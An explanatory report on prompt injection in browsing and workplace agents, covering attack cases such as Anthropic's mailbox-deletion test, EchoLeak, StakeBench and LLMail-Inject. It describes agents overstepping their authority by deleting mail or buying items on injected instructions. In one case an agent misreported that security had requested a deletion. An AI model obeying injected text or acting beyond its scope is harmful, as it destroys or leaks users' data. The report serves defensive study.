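# Prompt injection in browsing and workplace agents, and how destructive actions by agents are measured

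## What browsing and workplace agents are, and two ways they cause damage

An AI agent is a language model that works in a loop. It reads inputs, calls software tools, and reads what they return until the task is finished. A chatbot produces text for a person to read, but an agent also produces requests that other software carries out, so its mistakes can affect a mailbox, a shopping account or a company's files. *A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (Chu, 2026) defines an agent as a system, built on a language model, that perceives its environment, keeps state over several turns, plans and carries out sequences of actions toward a goal, and changes its environment through tools or messages to other agents.

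A browsing agent reads web pages and clicks, types and navigates, often in the browser where the user is already logged in. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, offers one as a Chrome extension. A workplace agent connects to software for mail, files, calendars, messaging, sales or projects, usually through connectors, which let an agent read from or act in an outside service. The two kinds overlap. On several subscription plans, Anthropic now runs the Chrome extension's side panel as a session of Cowork, its workplace agent.

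A browsing agent acts through the user's own logged-in sessions, so when it clicks a "buy" button, the shop will normally treat the click as the user's. The agent can therefore do roughly what the user can, except where the user or the vendor has restricted it. Anthropic's *Piloting Claude in Chrome* (2025), for example, describes an agent whose users can grant or revoke access site by site, and which Anthropic blocks from some categories of site, including financial services. A workplace agent has whatever permissions the user or an administrator granted to each connector, which may range from read access to a single calendar to access to every document an employee can open.

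### The agent loop

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), a public description of how the company wants its models to behave, defines the parts of the loop. A conversation is a list of messages, and each message has a role that identifies its source: system (OpenAI), developer (whoever built the application), user, assistant (the model) or tool (the output of a program). A run goes as follows.

1. The user makes a request, such as "draft replies to this week's meeting invitations". The application puts it into the context window, the stretch of text that the model can take into account at one time. A system or developer message in the same window lists the available tools and explains how to call them.
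2. The model generates a message. If the message names a tool as its recipient, it is a tool call: a structured request, for instance to open the inbox or to delete a particular file.
3. Software outside the model executes the call.
4. The application appends the result to the conversation as a new message with the tool role. The result may be a web page, the text of an email or an error notice.
5. The application invokes the model again on the whole conversation, which is now longer. Steps 2 to 4 repeat until the model generates a message that ends its turn.

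The model can act on the mailbox only by writing a request. The software that executes the request checks whether it is well formed and permitted, but ordinarily has no information about why the model made it. Tool results stay in the context while the model generates later calls, so a sentence the agent read early in a task can affect an action many steps later.

### Instructions and data in one stream

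A well-built web form passes a customer's name to the database as a value, so the database will not run it as a command whatever the customer types. Language models have no equivalent separation between commands and data. The application converts every message into tokens (words or pieces of words), and the model receives them as one sequence. Role labels in that sequence, which the application sets and the model cannot change, indicate where each passage came from. But nothing in this design prevents the model from acting on an instruction in a tool result just as it would on the same instruction from the user.

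Wallace, Xiao and colleagues (2024), in *The Instruction Hierarchy*, compared the situation to an operating system that runs every program in kernel mode, with unrestricted access to the machine. Their remedy, developed at OpenAI, ranks instructions by privilege, as operating systems do with programs. The developer's system message ranks highest, the user's messages come next, and third-party content such as search results ranks lowest. When two instructions conflict, the model should follow the higher-ranked one. OpenAI now separates its own messages from the developer's, and *Improving instruction hierarchy in frontier LLMs* (2026) gives the order, from highest to lowest, as system, developer, user, tool.

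A simpler rule would be never to follow anything in third-party content, but it would make agents much less useful. Wallace and colleagues give the example of a user who wants a basketball score and a web page with the words "Click here" for that score. Following those words serves the request. They therefore distinguish aligned instructions, which share the goals of the higher-ranking ones, from misaligned instructions, which oppose them or have nothing to do with them. The model should follow the former and ignore the latter. (For training purposes their first version took the cruder line and treated every instruction met during browsing or tool use as misaligned.)

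The rule in the *Model Spec* falls between these positions. Tool outputs, file attachments and quoted text have no authority by default, and the model should treat any instructions in them as information. A user can delegate authority to them, though, often implicitly. For example, someone who asks a coding agent to add a feature expects it to respect the project's README. In such cases, OpenAI directs the model to ignore instructions clearly unrelated to the task, follow those that are clearly intended and low in risk, and ask when an instruction might be intended but could have serious side effects. The model therefore has to judge what the user meant, and an attacker can try to mislead it.

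The hierarchy is also a trained tendency, not an enforced boundary. In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI acknowledges that its production models do not yet fully match the specification, partly because training cannot cover every situation and partly because models sometimes generalise from it in unintended ways. How much training on the hierarchy has reduced successful attacks is a separate question that has to be measured.

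### Direct injection, indirect injection and jailbreaks

Prompt injection is text that makes a model follow instructions its user or operator did not authorise. In direct injection, the person typing to the model supplies the text, as when a customer tries to talk a car dealer's chatbot into selling a car for a dollar. In indirect injection, the text is in content the agent reads while it works, and whoever wrote it may never interact with the agent.

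Greshake, Endres and colleagues (2023) introduced the concept of indirect injection in *Not what you've signed up for*. Until then, researchers had mostly assumed that the attacker was the user. Greshake and colleagues pointed out that once an application retrieves outside text, a stranger can plant instructions where the application is likely to find them. They demonstrated such attacks on Bing's GPT-4 chat and on test applications of their own, and argued that for a model with retrieval, processing untrusted text is comparable to executing untrusted code. The user, who is the attacker in a direct injection, is usually the victim of an indirect one.

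A jailbreak, unlike a prompt injection, is a prompt designed to get around a model's safety training, so that the model helps with something it would otherwise refuse, such as writing a phishing email. It need not conflict with any instruction from the developer. An indirect injection may contain only requests for ordinary office work, such as forwarding an email or deleting a file, which a model would have no obvious reason to refuse. Early usage was looser, and Greshake and colleagues counted attempts to get around content restrictions as prompt injection. The terms are now separated more clearly. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), the safety documentation for a model released in September 2026, reports jailbreaks, direct injections and indirect injections separately.

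An injection in pasted text falls between the direct and indirect kinds. A user may copy an article from a web page and paste it into the conversation without noticing an instruction at the end. The injection is indirect in that a third party wrote it, but it arrives under the user role with the user's authority, so role labels offer no protection. OpenAI wants the model to infer where the pasted material begins and ends, treat it as quoted text, and check with the user before doing anything with serious consequences.

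### Two routes to damage

An agent can do harm because a third party redirected it, or because it overstepped without any attacker. OpenAI lists an example of each under "misaligned goals". In one, an assistant follows malicious instructions hidden in a website. In the other, the user says "clean up my desktop" and the assistant deletes all the files. Grouping them makes sense when judging whether the agent did what the user wanted, but anyone trying to prevent the damage needs to separate the causes. *Taxonomy and Consistency Analysis of Safety Benchmarks for AI Agents* (Li, Fung and colleagues, 2026) does this by sorting risks by root cause rather than visible behaviour, so indirect injection and the agent's own misuse of tools fall into different categories even when both end in a deleted file.

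Overstepping has several causes. An agent may fill in a wrong detail, such as the recipient of a message, or read a request too broadly. In coding work, OpenAI attributes misaligned behaviour mostly to a mix of overeagerness to complete the task and an assumption that whatever the user has not clearly forbidden is allowed. Li and colleagues add a cause specific to long tasks. When the context window fills up, the application may summarise the earlier conversation, and the summary can drop an instruction such as "confirm before acting". The agent then carries on without it. A filter for malicious text would catch none of these errors, because they can all occur without any.

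### The mailbox test

Anthropic published a clear example of the first route on 26 August 2025, when it announced a limited pilot of its browser extension, then called Claude for Chrome. *Piloting Claude for Chrome* (Willison, 2025) covered the announcement the same day. Two days earlier, Willison had written that he expected the whole idea of an agentic browser extension to be "fatally flawed". Anthropic's post gave his concern some support. It reported that 23.6% of its testers' deliberate attacks on the extension succeeded before the company added new defences.

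In one of the successful attacks, the testers planted an email in the user's inbox. It imitated a message from the user's employer, asked for emails to be deleted for "mailbox hygiene", and claimed that no further confirmation was necessary. In terms of the agent's loop, the attack runs roughly as follows. The user gives the agent a task that involves going through the inbox. The agent opens the inbox, and the planted email enters the context window as part of a tool result. The model then generates tool calls that follow the email's instruction, selecting messages and deleting them. The browser executes the clicks in the user's session. The agent reads back a page with fewer messages on it, which looks like progress, and continues. Anthropic reports that Claude deleted the mail without asking the user and said the security team had requested it.

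The agent had legitimate access to the mailbox and made only clicks that the user could have made, so no step involved a break-in. The failure came in the third step, when the model treated a stranger's text as an instruction. The email had no authority under the hierarchy, and the sender's claim to speak for the employer should not have given it any.

An attacker can hide an injection from the human reader. In an example from Anthropic's *Mitigating the risk of prompt injections in browser use*, an email that appears to come from a vendor contains white text directing the agent to forward confidential messages to an outside address. The mailbox email instead resembled ordinary phishing, with a plausible sender, an official reason and an assurance that nobody needed to check. OpenAI reports in *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (2026) that the most effective real attacks increasingly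 take this form. They are harder to filter because the same sentences could appear in a genuine notice from an IT department.

With the new defences in place, Claude identified the email as a probable phishing attempt and did not act on it. The test shows that the attack was possible and that Anthropic could stop this instance of it. It is weaker evidence about ordinary use at the time, because Anthropic ran all these tests in an experimental autonomous mode, in which the agent asked for confirmation less often.

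The same loss could occur without an attacker. OpenAI gives the example of a user who asks an assistant to clean up a mailbox by unsubscribing from unread newsletters and deleting promotional emails from the last six months. OpenAI marks it as a violation if the assistant immediately starts unsubscribing and deleting in bulk without showing the user what will go. In the approved version, the assistant offers to list the newsletters first and to archive the promotional emails instead of deleting them. The tool calls in the violating version could be identical to those in Anthropic's test.

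### Destructive, irreversible and unauthorised actions

Three words describe the damage, and they are easy to run together.

An action is unauthorised when it falls outside what the user or operator has allowed, even if the agent has the technical access to take it, as the mailbox test shows. OpenAI calls this limit a "scope of autonomy", an understanding between user and assistant about which sub-goals the assistant may pursue, which side effects are acceptable, such as spending money, and when it must stop and ask. For example, an agent that buys a plane ticket when the user wanted only a list of prices has acted without authority.

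A destructive action deletes, overwrites or corrupts data, or disables a service, without authority. For example, an agent that deletes a user's mail on a stranger's instruction has taken a destructive action, but not if the user asked it to delete that mail.

An irreversible action is one that nobody can undo in practice. Sending an email is the usual example. Li and colleagues observe that a developer can filter a harmful sentence out of a chatbot's output, but has no comparable way to undo a sent message or a cleared payment.

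All destructive actions are thus unauthorised, but otherwise the properties come apart.

| Action | Destroys data or disables a service | Can be undone | Authorised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent erases a folder that has no backup, unasked | Yes | No | No |
| Agent moves a folder to the trash, unasked | Yes | Yes, until someone empties the trash | No |
| Agent buys a refundable ticket, unasked | No | Yes | No |
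| Agent forwards confidential mail to an outsider | No | No | No |
| Agent sends a reply that the user approved | No | No | Yes |

Some of these answers depend on the surrounding software rather than the agent. For example, whether a deleted mailbox can be recovered depends on how long the mail service keeps deleted messages.

Developers do not use the term "destructive action" consistently. The summary of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra system card lists unauthorised transactions, data loss, excessive access and circumvention of controls as examples of "misaligned and potentially destructive actions". In the detailed results, "destructive action" is only one of seven categories. The others are unauthorised transactions, data exfiltration (sending data to someone who should not have it), service disruption, security weakening, unauthorised external communication and circumventing restrictions. A model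 could therefore score zero for destructive action in those results and still have spent the user's money or sent out private mail.

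## How an instruction on a web page becomes an action in the browser

In the mailbox test, the planted text arrived as an email. On the web, a stranger can put it in many more places, including shop reviews, seller descriptions, forum comments, and ads that load inside other companies' pages. Wherever the text sits, it must pass through the same stages to do harm. The software around the model converts the page into a form the model can take in, the model reads the planted text with the rest of the page, the model changes its plan, and the browser carries out the new plan using the accounts the user is logged in to. The attack fails if any stage fails, sometimes for reasons unrelated to security, such as the agent getting lost before it reaches the right page.

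### What the model receives in place of the page

A site sends the browser a page's text and markup as HTML. The browser builds a tree of elements from the HTML (the Document Object Model, or DOM), applies the styling, runs the scripts and paints the result on the screen. An agent's software can copy the page at several points in this process. *Whose Agent Are You?* (Kang, Jeong and colleagues, 2026) sorts web agents by the kind of copy they mainly use. Browser Use, an open-source framework, parses the HTML. WebSurfer, part of Microsoft's AutoGen, relies on the accessibility tree, which browsers build for screen readers. OpenAI's Operator and the computer-use tools of Claude and Gemini work from screenshots. Some agents combine these kinds of copy.

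Raw HTML is verbose. Developers can filter it or use the accessibility tree, which lists each element's role, label and state and leaves out the decoration. In *Building Browser Agents*, Vardanyan (2025), the founder of FillApp, a company that operates a browser agent, describes a form field for "Total Weight (kg)" that took more than 100 lines of raw HTML but two entries in the tree.

The shorter forms omit information that matters for security. *TimeWarp* (2026) shows an early Wikipedia home page as HTML, as a tree and as a screenshot. The HTML includes each link's address, while the tree gives only a number, the link's label, and whether it is clickable and visible. *Region4Web* (2026) puts the address back, but only for links and images that have no label. An agent that works from a tree may therefore be unable to tell where a link goes until it clicks on it.

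An agent that works from screenshots also cannot see the address a button leads to. Zhang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking Web Agent Defenses Against Adaptive Visual Prompt Injection*, built test pages that exploit this, with an ordinary-looking button in the screenshot and a hostile address in the HTML. Some of their agents were also given a list of clickable elements, but it included only a number, a role and a label for each. A detector that inspects only the screenshot cannot see the address either.

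Filtering can also help the defender by accident. *Constructing Challenging Browser-Use Tasks by Controlled Environment Interventions* (2026) describes a filter that drops any element that is off-screen, hidden by styling, or covered by another element. The filter is meant to remove useless material, but it also keeps the model from seeing any instruction planted in those elements. It has no rule about white text on a white background, so an instruction hidden that way could still reach the model.

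Screenshots leave out HTML comments and undisplayed text. They also leave out anything further down the page until the agent scrolls, whereas an agent that reads the DOM may take in the whole page at once. But screenshots include words inside images, which the other forms usually lack. They are also the only useful form for applications such as Google Sheets and Figma, which draw much of their content on a canvas with no separate elements in the DOM.

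| Form of the page | Keeps | Commonly drops |
|---|---|---|
| HTML or DOM | Text, link addresses, comments, text that styling hides | Appearance on screen, words inside images |
| Accessibility tree | Roles, labels and states of elements | Link addresses, colours and layout, controls without labels |
| Screenshot | Layout, images, whatever a person would see | Link addresses, comments, undisplayed text, content further down the page |
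| Plain text | The words | All markup, including any sign that a passage was hidden |

In *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, Khodayari, Acharya and colleagues (2026) tested whether these differences change an agent's behaviour. They took 100 different injections from real web pages and gave each page to 13 models in four forms, asking only for a summary. The models followed the injected instruction in 3.9% of runs with plain text, 1.1% with HTML, 1.1% with a structured snapshot of the rendered page, and 0.2% with the server's raw response. They suggest that this is because site owners had hidden most of these instructions from human readers. The markup shows that a passage was hidden, while in plain text it looks like any other sentence on the page.

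Failed runs partly explain some of the low rates. About a fifth of the HTML runs and a quarter of the raw-response runs produced errors, which the researchers attribute to pages too long for the model's context window. Excluding these runs raises the HTML rate only to about 1.4%, so most of the gap remains.

There is less evidence from full agents. *It's a TRAP! Task-Redirecting Agent Persuasion Benchmark for Web Agents* (2025) tested Gemini 2.5 Flash in a calendar application, with either the accessibility tree alone or the tree plus a screenshot. Attacks succeeded in 8.7% of runs with the tree alone and 10.5% with the screenshot added, a difference well within what chance could produce. The comparison could easily have missed a moderate effect, because each condition had about 105 runs and the agent completed only around a tenth of its ordinary tasks.

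### From reading to acting

Once the text is in the context window, the model may ignore it, warn the user about it or follow it, and these responses can overlap. In six of their runs, Khodayari and colleagues saw a model identify the malicious instruction and follow it anyway.

If the model follows the text, its next tool call serves the attacker's plan. The code around the model, often called the harness, then turns that call into a click. *What It Is, Not What It Says* (2026) explains the two usual ways. When the model works from text, the harness numbers every element, the model names a number, and the harness clicks that element. When the model works from a screenshot, it gives the coordinates of a point on the screen. In some products, such as Perplexity's Comet, the agent is part of the browser, while others control an ordinary browser from outside with automation tools. In either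 case, if the browser holds the user's cookies, the small files that let a site recognise a logged-in user, they accompany the click.

An attack usually takes more than one click. Zhang and colleagues distinguish three stages: diversion, where the agent reaches the attacker's page; engagement, where it starts to interact with that page; and compromise, where it does what the attacker wanted, such as submitting a password or downloading a file. A study that counts diversions will report a higher success rate than one that counts compromises, even if the agents behave identically.

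An attack can still fail between these stages. The harness may refuse the call, the user may decline to confirm it, or the agent may miss its target. Vardanyan found that vision models often failed to hit the right day in a calendar whose cells were 24 pixels wide. The page can also change between the agent's observation and its action, which can either stop the attack or help the attacker. *Atomicity for Agents* (2026) examines this gap.

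### The same-origin policy

Browsers had to restrict untrusted code long before agents existed. Web pages can run scripts, and a user may have a bank's site and a malicious site open at the same time. The same-origin policy prevents a script from one origin from reading or changing another origin's pages or cookies. An origin is roughly a website (strictly, the combination of protocol, domain name and port in an address). The policy also covers frames, the boxes in which one page displays another, so an advertisement in a frame from another origin and the page around it cannot read each other.

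The same-origin policy restricts code in web pages, but not the user, who can read a bank balance in one tab and type it into another. An agent that reads and types for the user can do the same. The security firm Trail of Bits, in *Lack of isolation in agentic browsers resurfaces old vulnerabilities* (2026), divides an agentic browser into four trust zones: the agent's conversation, the outside servers that run the model, each website the user visits, and the wider internet. Ordinary tasks require the agent to move data between these zones. Google acknowledges that an unrestricted agent, if compromised, could bypass Site Isolation, another boundary that Chrome's security depends on, and has begun to limit which origins Chrome's own agent may use.

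### Seven agentic browsers

In *Agentic Browsers and the Same-Origin Policy*, Roesner and Kohlbrenner (2026), at the University of Washington, tested by hand how seven products handle this boundary. They ran the tests in late January and early February 2026, using the latest stable version of each browser.

The researchers put test pages on two domains they controlled, each page with different facts about a fictional Alice. One page said that Alice likes cats and contained a frame from the other domain that said she likes horses. They opened the page, asked the agent which animals Alice likes, and checked whether the answer included horses. They put the names of other animals in a second tab, in a hidden element, far down the page, and in text that appeared only if the browser sent a particular cookie. They used other pages to test whether the agent would fill in a form at the user's request,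 and whether it would do so on instructions from the page.

A behaviour counted as present if it appeared once. When an agent did not do something, the test was run at least three times in fresh conversations. The results therefore show what each agent sometimes does, but not how often. A "no" can mean that the software makes the action impossible or only that the model declined.

| Browser agent | Reads frames from other sites | Reads other sites' tabs | Types into pages for the user | Obeyed the test page |
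|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT Atlas, Agent Mode | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Chrome with Gemini | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Claude for Chrome | Yes | With permission | Yes | No |
| Perplexity Comet | Yes | No | Yes, except passwords | No |
| ChatGPT Atlas, ordinary mode | No | Through chat memory | With permission | With permission |
| Edge with Copilot | No | Yes | No | No |
| Brave Leo AI | No | With permission | No | No |
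| Firefox AI Mode | No | No | No | No |

The agents in the first four rows can both read a frame from another site and type into a page, so an attacker can use them to steal data. Suppose a page with private information displays a malicious advertisement in a frame, and the user asks for a summary. The agent reads the page and the advertisement together. If it follows an instruction in the advertisement, it can copy the private information into a form that the advertiser controls. The browser doesn't block this because no script has crossed from one origin to another.

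A malicious page can also steal data from a sensitive frame embedded in it. Roesner and Kohlbrenner consider this less dangerous because third-party frames on the modern web generally contain no secrets.

The researchers carried out the whole theft only on Atlas in Agent Mode, where it worked in both directions with a simplified injection. For Chrome with Gemini, Claude for Chrome and Comet, they showed that the preconditions exist but had no injection that worked. In their deliberately crude test, the user asked the agent to take whatever actions the page specified, and the models in those three products refused. The researchers put little weight on the refusals because they had not tried to write a sophisticated injection, and other people keep finding ones that succeed. They argue that the same-origin policy in these browsers is now only as strong as the model's resistance to prompt injection.

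That conclusion seems right for the permissive settings they used. Claude for Chrome ran in a mode that lets it act without asking, and Atlas had access to the user's logins. In a separate demonstration, Claude for Chrome followed an instruction in a frame from another site and changed a page, but only after the user approved.

An attacker's potential gain also depended on what each agent could read and do. Every agent saw pages as the logged-in user would. Atlas in Agent Mode and Claude for Chrome could read a password that the page displayed as dots. Claude for Chrome was also the only agent that ran its own JavaScript in a page. Copilot read other sites' tabs freely but could not send the data out by typing it into a page. Firefox AI Mode, the most restricted product, does little more than pass on the page's text when the user clicks a summary button.

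Content that an agent remembers from earlier pages can mislead a user even without an injected instruction. Atlas, Gemini and Comet drew on past conversations across tabs, and towards the end of the experiments Comet could list animals from pages all over the test sites. In the same way, a user who asks for their bank's telephone number could get a false one that the agent read on a phishing page weeks earlier.

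Google, Microsoft and Brave engaged with the findings. OpenAI declined the report, saying it did not include a full end-to-end injection attack. Perplexity also declined it, according to the University of Washington, and Anthropic and Firefox did not respond. Gifts from Microsoft, whose browser was among the seven, paid for part of the research. Roesner and Kohlbrenner advise users to avoid agentic browsers for now.

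### StakeBench: injections in a simulated shop

*Who Pays the Price?* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) measured how often injections work against shopping agents. Its benchmark, StakeBench, simulates a shop with a working catalogue, checkout and order system. In the indirect attacks, the attacker can write only reviews, ratings and product details, as a real customer or seller could. The agent receives an ordinary shopping task, and an attack counts as successful only if the agent carries out the attacker's aim, for example by buying an unwanted product or disclosing personal information.

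The researchers wrote 22 attack templates and adapted each to 12 product categories, for a total of 264 cases. They ran every case three times on each of four combinations of agent and model, for 3,168 runs in all. The agents were NanoBrowser, a browser extension with separate modules for planning and navigation, and Browser Use, which has a single control loop. The models were GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash, both from 2025 and since surpassed by newer models. For comparison, nine of the templates tampered with the user's own request. The other 13 tested indirect injection and accounted for 1,872 of the runs.

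| Agent and model | Indirect attack succeeded | Indirect attack disrupted the user's task | Direct attack succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|
| NanoBrowser, GPT-5 | 41.67% | 22.86% | 79.01% |
| NanoBrowser, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 68.59% | 36.97% | 85.80% |
| Browser Use, GPT-5 | 52.99% | 19.23% | 92.28% |
| Browser Use, Gemini 2.5 Flash | 53.85% | 45.30% | 76.85% |

Replacing GPT-5 with Gemini raised the success rate of indirect injections by 27 points on NanoBrowser and by less than one point on Browser Use. A model's result in one agent therefore does not reliably predict its result in another, and Wang and colleagues conclude that testing has to cover the complete system.

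These rates are many times higher than the 0.2% to 3.9% that Khodayari and colleagues found. The attacks were quite different. Khodayari and colleagues used whatever site owners had happened to write, much of it aimed at crawlers, and asked only for a summary. Wang and colleagues tried out their templates on agents beforehand, discarded many that did not work reliably or were unrealistic, and fitted the rest to the shopping tasks. (The trial runs used other models, so they did not tune the attacks to GPT-5 or Gemini 2.5 Flash.)

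Attacks aimed at the user succeeded in about half of runs on both agents but disrupted the user's task in fewer than a fifth. Someone who checks only that the order went through could easily miss an extra item added by an attack. Attacks aimed at other sellers, for instance by distorting reviews or cancelling orders, succeeded in 57% to 60% of runs and were about twice as likely to disrupt the task.

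Wang and colleagues then varied three conditions to see what makes an attack more likely to work.

Injected instructions succeeded most often when the attacker's goal was close to the user's. In one experiment, researchers took a template that tries to induce a purchase and varied the attacker's goal. When the attacker's product belonged to the category the user was shopping for, the attack succeeded in 70.83% of runs on Browser Use and 79.17% on NanoBrowser. With a product from another category, the rates fell to 30.56% and 27.78%. When the injected goal was not a purchase, the rate on Browser Use fell to 5.56%, while NanoBrowser stayed at 27.78% and failed to do the user's own task properly in nearly half its runs. The pattern fits the distinction that Wallace and colleagues drew between aligned and misaligned instructions. An agent shopping for a kettle has difficulty telling injected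 advice to buy a particular kettle from useful content.

The researchers tested whether consistency in the surrounding cues affects an injection's success by keeping a malicious review fixed and changing the star rating beside it. GPT-5 followed the injection in 55.56% of runs when the rating matched the review's negative tone, and in 19.44% when the rating contradicted it. Gemini 2.5 Flash followed it in 86.11% of runs with either rating. GPT-5 therefore seems to have checked the rating against the review, but this is little use as a defence because whoever writes the review also sets the rating.

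Runs with Browser Use started at the shop's home page, the search results, the product page or the injected text itself. Attacks succeeded in 70.8% of runs that started at the home page and 97.2% of those that started at the injected text. Judging by the run records, the rate was lower from the home page because the agent sometimes failed before reaching the text, not because it was less likely to follow it. Wang and colleagues infer that their overall rates understate the danger to a more capable agent, which would reach the injected text more often. The inference holds if the more capable agent is just as likely to follow the text once it gets there, which StakeBench does not test.

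A small additional experiment tested the effect of altering a product image. When agents chose among three packs of Diet Pepsi with no ratings, they picked the 15-pack 10% of the time. After the researchers added false promotional claims to its picture and changed nothing else on the page, the agents picked it 76.67% of the time. Adding a low rating reduced that to 23.33%. An agent that read only the accessibility tree would presumably not have detected the change to the picture.

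StakeBench covers a single shop and tests no defences. GPT-5 judged success, and its labels matched those of human reviewers about 91% of the time in a check of half the runs. Differences of a few points between configurations therefore mean little, but the large differences are much more reliable.

### Two tests of released or nearly released products

Perplexity hired Trail of Bits to test Comet in April 2025, before its launch. *Using threat modeling and prompt injection to audit Comet* (Trail of Bits, February 2026) reports that when a user asked the assistant to summarise an attacker's page, the page could make it send messages from the user's Gmail account to the attacker's server. The testers used four injection techniques, alone or in combination. The report gives no success rates, and its results apply to a version that predates the public release. Perplexity's security lead said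 the audit helped the company close the gaps before launch.

Brave, which makes a competing browser, published a prompt injection attack on Comet in August 2025, after Comet's launch. Vardanyan recounts that when the user asked for a summary of a page, hidden instructions on the page led the assistant to fetch one-time passwords from the user's email.

"BioShocking", which LayerX published on 29 June 2026, covers more products in less depth. LayerX sells browser security software, so it has a commercial interest in showing that AI browsers are unsafe. Its researchers built one malicious page and tried it on ChatGPT Atlas, Comet, Fellou, Genspark Browser, Sigma Browser and Anthropic's Chrome extension. All six agents copied login credentials from a code repository open in the user's session and handed them over. The credentials were test data in a controlled environment. LayerX does not report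 how many attempts each agent took.

LayerX says that OpenAI fixed the problem, Perplexity closed the report without acting on it, and the makers of Fellou, Genspark and Sigma never answered. Anthropic received its report in January 2026, three months after the others, and LayerX lists Anthropic's patch as having failed. These responses all concern one demonstration, and a fix for it might not change which sites the agent can read. OpenAI had declined the Washington report, which was about that access.

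## How injected instructions reach agents that handle mail, files and messages

Anyone who knows an employee's email address can put text into the inbox that the employee's agent reads, so an attacker can choose both the victim and the timing. An attacker who plants text on a web page, by contrast, has to wait for an agent to visit it. Calendar invitations, support tickets and shared files give outsiders similar access, and a company cannot simply close these channels because customers and suppliers need them. Work messages also contain many legitimate requests, so an agent cannot treat every request as an attack.

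Workplace agents hold private data by design. A browsing agent can do many tasks on public pages, but an assistant that answers questions about a project is of little use without the project's files. Workplace agents may also run unattended, for example when they sort mail overnight or start work whenever a ticket arrives. In September 2026 OpenAI added an appendix about "dots", always-on agents that run on GPT-6 Astra, to that model's system card. Human approval is harder to rely on when an agent runs unattended. Meta concedes in *Agents Rule of Two* (2025), its design advice for developers, that asking a person to approve the steps of a background process can be disruptive or ineffective.

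### Private data, untrusted content and a way out

*The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) names three capabilities that together let an attacker steal data through an agent: access to private data, exposure to untrusted content, and the ability to communicate externally. Besides sending mail, an agent can leak information by loading an image from an outside server or by providing a link that the user clicks. A single mail connector may supply all three capabilities, since it can let the agent read private messages, read messages from strangers, and send replies.

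An injected instruction can steal data only if the agent reads untrusted input, has access to private data and can send data out, so removing any one of these prevents the theft. Meta gives the example of a hypothetical Email-Bot that receives a spam email telling it to collect the contents of the inbox and forward them to the attacker. If the bot reads mail only from trusted senders, the instruction never reaches the model. If it runs in a test environment, it has no real mail to forward. If it can send mail only to trusted recipients, or only after a person has checked the draft, the inbox contents don't reach the attacker.

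An injected instruction can make an agent delete data even if the agent has no way to send data out. In Anthropic's mailbox test, the agent deleted the user's mail without sending any of it to the attacker.

| Capability removed | Theft through injection | Deletion through injection | Deletion by the agent's own mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Untrusted content | Prevented | Prevented | Still possible |
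| Private data | Little to steal | Still possible wherever the agent can write | Still possible |
| Outward channel | Data cannot leave | Still possible | Still possible |

Of these measures, only keeping out untrusted content stops an injected deletion, and it is usually the hardest to apply to a mailbox. In *New prompt injection papers*, Willison (2025) acknowledged that the three-part combination covers only data theft. He welcomed Meta's version, which widens the third capability to "change state or communicate externally". Meta bases a design rule for unsupervised agents on this version.

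### EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by retrieving relevant emails and files and adding them to the model's context. In January 2025, researchers at Aim Labs, part of the security company Aim Security, found that an outsider could use this process to extract a company's internal data. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) reconstructs the case, largely from Aim Labs' account.

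The attacker sent the employee one email from outside the organisation. When the employee later asked Copilot an ordinary question about work, Copilot retrieved the email together with internal material, and the model followed the instructions in the email. Confidential details from the employee's context then went to a server the attacker controlled, with nothing on the screen to show that any data had left. The attack is usually described as "zero-click" because the employee did not have to open the email or click on anything, though they did have to use Copilot.

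Aim Labs reported the flaw privately to Microsoft, which fixed it on its own servers in May 2025, so customers had nothing to install. Microsoft published an advisory for the flaw (CVE-2025-32711) on 11 June. According to SC Media's *Microsoft 365 Copilot ‘zero-click’ vulnerability enabled data exfiltration*, the flaw had a severity score of 9.3 out of 10, and Microsoft found no exploitation outside the research.

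Reddy and Gujral call EchoLeak the first known case of a prompt injection causing concrete data theft in a production system. EchoLeak was a demonstration by researchers, and the claim is doubtful if such demonstrations count. Willison lists more than a dozen earlier demonstrations of data theft, starting with ChatGPT in April 2023 and including Google Bard, Slack and Amazon Q. He notes that vendors fixed almost all of the vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the route through which the data left. Such a fix protects the data but leaves the model just as easy to redirect, so it might not stop an attacker who wants something deleted.

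A year after EchoLeak, Microsoft's advisory *M365 Copilot Information Disclosure Vulnerability* (4 June 2026) described another flaw that could leak data from Copilot. The flaw was critical, but Microsoft had already fixed it and nobody was known to have exploited it. The Hacker News' *One-Click Microsoft 365 Copilot Flaw Could Have Let Attackers Steal Emails* reports that the security company Varonis found the flaw and showed that it could expose emails, calendar details and indexed files. Unlike EchoLeak, the attack required the victim to click a link.

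### The LLMail-Inject challenge

A disclosed flaw proves that an attack is possible, but it doesn't show how hard the flaw was to find. *LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) provides evidence on that difficulty from a public contest to attack a simulated email assistant. Between December 2024 and April 2025, 839 participants made 461,640 submissions in two phases.

Each submission was a single email. The simulated user then made a fixed request, such as a summary of the ten latest messages or a question about a project. To succeed, the email had to be among those the assistant retrieved, get past whatever detector was in use, and make the model send a particular message to a particular address. In the hardest scenario, that message had to contain a profit forecast from another email in the mailbox. Participants knew how the defences worked in general, received feedback on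 each stage, and faced no penalty for failing. The assistant ran on either Phi-3-medium, an open model from Microsoft, or OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini.

Fewer than 1% of submissions in the first phase succeeded from end to end. The stages show where the others failed:

| Stage, first phase | Submissions remaining |
|---|---|
| Submitted | 371,000 |
| Retrieved by the assistant | 362,000 |
| Not caught by a detector | 180,000 |
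| Made the model send an email | 7,200 |
| Sent it to the right address | 6,100 |
| With the right content | 3,000 |

Only 4% of the submissions that escaped detection made the model send an email, compared with nearly 19% of those the detectors caught. Participants evidently had trouble writing text that could redirect the model and still pass as normal mail.

The 1% figure understates how vulnerable the assistant was, because a real attacker can send more than one email. Of the teams that tried to steal the profit forecast from GPT-4o-mini, 60% eventually beat the text classifier, 32% beat a second language model acting as a judge, and 17% beat all the defences at once. Averaged over the scenarios, successful teams needed about 89 attempts against the classifier and 506 against the judge.

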